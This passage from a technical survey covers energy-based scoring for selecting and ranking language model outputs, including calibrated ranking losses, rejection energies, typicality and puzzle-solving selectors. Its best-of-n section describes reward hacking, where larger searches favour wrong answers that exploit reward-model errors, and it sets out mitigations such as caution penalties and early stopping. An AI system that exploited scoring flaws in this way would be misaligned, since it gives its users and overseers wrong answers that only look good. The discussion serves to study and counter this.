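2. A softmax across advertisements in the same context, such as those one user saw within ten minutes. For a clicked advertisement, this compares its "click" logit with the "click" logits of the others. For an advertisement without a click, it compares the "no click" logits.

For an item x with label k in context z, the second part is

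-log [ exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_k(x_i)) ]

where the sum covers all the items x_i in that context. This has the same form as the contrastive term that Xu and Zhang used for text classifiers, except that the comparison stays within one context.

The second part of the loss constrains the overall level of each candidate's logits, which cross-entropy leaves free. Candidates A and B from the first section have ("correct", "incorrect") logits of (3, 1) and (5, 4). If A is correct and B is not, the second part is 2.13 for A and 0.05 for B, a total of 2.18. Adding 4 to both of A's logits leaves the cross-entropy unchanged but lowers this total to 1.44. Adding 4 to the logits of both candidates changes neither part of the loss, so each context still has one free constant.

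Energies from JRC are therefore comparable within a context but not across contexts. The difference between an item's two logits is comparable both within and across contexts, because cross-entropy ties it to the probability of a click. Sheng and colleagues use this difference for the final prediction.

The data used to test JRC came from Alibaba's advertising system and included 1.8 billion training examples. In the table, ranking quality is the AUROC computed for each user and then averaged. The last column shows the number of clicks each model predicted divided by the number that occurred, so the ideal value is 1.

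| Training loss | Ranking quality | Predicted clicks / actual clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.664 | 1.12 |
| Softmax across items only | 0.671 | 27.16 |
| Cross-entropy plus a loss on pairs, with one logit | 0.667 | 1.13 |
| JRC | 0.671 | 1.10 |

The loss that only compared items ranked them well but predicted 27 times too many clicks, because it did not set the level of the scores. JRC ranked almost equally well and kept usable probabilities. The choice of context strongly affected ranking quality, which was only 0.665 when the softmax covered a whole training batch instead of one user's session. For generated text, the natural equivalent of a session is a set of answers to the same prompt, though Sheng and colleagues tested only advertisements and product recommendations.

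Marín's ZeroPoint removes the remaining constant by fixing the energy of "none of these" at zero. An option with energy -a, where a is its depth, gets the weight

exp(a/T) - 1

and "none of these" gets the weight exp(b). Dividing by the total of all the weights gives the probabilities. Training sets the two numbers T and b, which are the same for every input (0.258 and 4.52 in the released model). A single option therefore has a probability of 0.34 at a depth of 1 and 0.96 at a depth of 2. The model selects "none of these" when no option is deeper than about 1.17, whatever the request.

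The fixed zero helps a model recognise when no option is correct, but it doesn't improve the model's choice among options. With the same encoder, Marín compared the fixed zero with a learned "reject" class and with a softmax trained only on lists that contained a correct option. All three ranked the correct option first in about 76% of the cases that had one. Counting correct refusals as well, the fixed zero and the reject class were right in 69.7% and 69.6% of cases, and the softmax in 61.3%. The difference comes from training on lists with no correct option. EORM's training skips the equivalent examples, problems where every sampled solution is wrong. Including them might help an answer verifier recognise when all its candidates are bad, but that would require a loss that compares energies with a fixed level.

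A fixed zero also works less well as the list grows, because unsuitable options rarely have a depth of exactly zero and their small weights add up. On a set of everyday requests, ZeroPoint's share of correct decisions fell from 90.5% with 20 options to 68.2% with 150, partly because ranking also became less accurate.

### Searching more candidates

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the best score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of being right, 50 attempts will include at least one right answer 99.5% of the time. Selecting by a perfect score would then yield a right answer, but with an imperfect score, each additional sample is also another chance for a wrong answer to score unusually well. Selecting answers that score well because of errors in the scoring is a form of reward hacking.

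Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers on the GSM8K word problems in 2021. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues studied how optimisation exploits flaws in reward models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this effect with a more recent language model, Llama 3.2 3B. They drew up to 512 answers per question and used a reward model trained on human preferences to choose among them. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell on all three benchmarks.

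They also tested a remedy called caution. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the language model. Its prediction error is large for unusual answers, and caution subtracts a constant multiple of this error from the reward. The table gives accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward, best | Reward, 512 | Reward with caution, 512 | Prediction error only, 512 |
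|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column comes from ignoring the reward and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error, which is roughly the most typical one. On the two harder benchmarks, this beat the reward model even at its best number of samples. Typicality doesn't directly measure correctness, but here it was safer to select by. Subtracting log p_LM from a residual energy provides similar protection, because it raises the energy of text that has low probability under the language model.

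Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, although it did not give the answer in the required format. Caution moved it to 996th place and ranked a short, correct solution in the required format higher. Familiar answers may therefore rank well partly because they end in the expected way.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains why accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Best-of-n succeeds when the best-scored right answer outscores the best-scored wrong one. Average scores matter most when there are few candidates, but the highest scores decide the outcome when there are many, so wrong answers can win if their scores vary more.

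In terms of energy, suppose the energies of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions. Right answers have a mean that is lower by d and a standard deviation of σ_r, while wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, σ_w. The lowest of n energies lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations below the mean. The best wrong answer therefore catches up with the best right one at about

n* = exp( d² / (2(σ_w - σ_r)²) )

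With d = 1, σ_r = 1 and σ_w = 1.3, this gives 259 candidates. Raising σ_w to 1.5 reduces the number to 7. The formula ignores how often the language model is right, so it gives only the scale at which the decline begins. It also shows why a score can do well on a benchmark of pairs and still fail in a large search. Accuracy on pairs determines whether a second candidate helps, but it is a poor guide to the extreme scores among hundreds of candidates.

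Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, using several reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Right answers scored higher on average in 89% of combinations. Wrong answers often had more variable scores, which is necessary for accuracy to fall as n grows. Accuracy kept rising with n in some settings and levelled off or fell in others.

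Their remedy is to stop sampling early. After drawing at least 32 candidates, the algorithm fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the better mean as the scores of right answers, and estimates n*. It stops if the wrong-answer distribution has the larger spread and at least the estimated n* candidates have been drawn. With the reward model most affected by reward hacking, this improved accuracy on the datasets where best-of-n accuracy declined, and it required fewer samples. Early stopping did not help where accuracy was still rising. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that right answers score better on average, so it can stop too soon on problems where they do not.

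*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb that reward-model errors prevent further gains beyond roughly 64 to 256 candidates. No single limit applies everywhere, probably because a modest change in the spread of the scores moves the formula's limit from hundreds of candidates to fewer than ten. EORM's main test used 256 candidates, the top of the guide's range, so its accuracy there doesn't show whether a larger search would help.

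### Likely text can be dull or wrong

Even if a language model matched human writing perfectly, its most probable text would not be a good example of that writing. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with an NLL of 0.11 per toss, but it occurs only about once in every 38,000 sequences. Nearly all sequences produced by tossing the coin contain between 4 and 16 tails, and their average NLL is about 0.33 per toss. They occur so often because there are so many of them, even though each one is less probable than all heads.

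Similarly, the NLL per token of human text tends to lie near the average for the language, in what information theory calls the typical set, and not near the minimum. Decoding methods that search for the most probable text often produce flat, repetitive passages, a problem known as the likelihood trap. A very low NLL can therefore be a warning sign, and NLL may be more useful for discarding implausible candidates than for choosing among plausible ones.

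Ratings of creative writing support the idea that the lowest-energy text may not be the best, though the effects are small. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used language models' probabilities to measure how strongly each text followed from its context. Texts that followed more closely received slightly lower quality ratings, with average correlations of -0.11 for human writing and -0.08 for machine writing. On one collection of stories, quality peaked at a moderate level of uncertainty for 79% of the models used to score human text.

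Predictability is a better sign of quality for factual questions, but it is far from reliable. A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample, as the trivia results in the previous section showed.

Average NLL does contain some information about which responses people prefer. Li tested Qwen2.5 models on the preference pairs in RewardBench and counted how often the preferred response had the lower average NLL. Agreement rose with model size and instruction tuning, but varied between types of question. The same count is a quick way to check an energy before using it for ranking. By Li's calculation, 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate the agreement to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The pairs must resemble the text to be ranked, and the result doesn't cover the extreme cases that a large search finds.

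Training can make a model less likely to rank a plausible but wrong answer above the correct one. *Punching Above Their Weight* compared several ways of training small language models to choose between candidate answers. Training that made the correct answer more likely improved the ranking somewhat. Training a classifier on both correct and incorrect answers improved it much more, because the classifier learned what distinguishes them.

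### Comparing selectors on the same candidates

*Energy-guided Recursive Model* compares an energy with other selectors on puzzles, where a program can check each answer exactly. A small recurrent network produced 128 candidate solutions to each puzzle, and each method chose from the same 128:

- Majority vote takes the most common complete solution.
- Confidence takes the solution with the highest average probability for the chosen symbols.
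- The halting logit is an output that the network learned for deciding when to stop refining a solution. The selector takes the candidate with the highest value.
- The task energy measures how well a solution fits the rules of the puzzle, and the selector takes the lowest.

For Sudoku, the task energy is low when the network gives high probability to valid arrangements of digits in each row, column and box. Consider a simplified row of two cells that must contain one 1 and one 2. If the network gives both cells a 90% probability of being 1, its confidence is 0.9, but the two valid arrangements have a total probability of only 0.18. The energy, which is the negative logarithm of this total, is 1.71. If the network instead gives a 90% probability to 1 in the first cell and to 2 in the second, its confidence is still 0.9, but the energy is only 0.20. The energy is higher in the first case because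 it is calculated from both cells together and so reflects the conflict between them.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. PPBench contains several types of logic puzzle, and "best possible" is the percentage of puzzles with at least one right answer among the candidates.

| Selector | Sudoku | PPBench | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 89.3 | 68.4 | 89.1 |
| Majority vote | 97.9 | 79.1 | 97.8 |
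| Halting logit | 98.5 | 83.4 | 97.3 |
| Confidence | 98.6 | 80.7 | 97.8 |
| Task energy | 98.8 | 88.0 | 99.3 |
| Best possible | 98.8 | 88.0 | 99.3 |

The task energy found a correct answer whenever there was one. The differences on Sudoku were tiny (five puzzles out of 2,048 between energy and confidence), but on PPBench the energy solved 14 more of the 301 puzzles than the next best method.

This success depends on knowing the rules. For mazes, the energy includes a direct check that the path connects the start to the goal without breaks or loops. The paper acknowledges that its comparisons don't separate the energy from an ordinary rule checker, which might do equally well. In a separate Sudoku experiment, the energy came from the network's own architecture instead of the rules. Using that energy solved 1,574 of 2,048 puzzles, the same number as using confidence. So the advantage in the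 table probably comes from the information about valid solutions rather than from expressing a score as an energy.

Ordinary text has no complete set of rules to encode. For language modelling, the paper instead used an energy built from records of which words had followed similar passages, which lowered perplexity from 44.19 to 43.42. But this energy adjusted the probability of each next token, so the result doesn't show that such an energy could choose the best of several finished answers.
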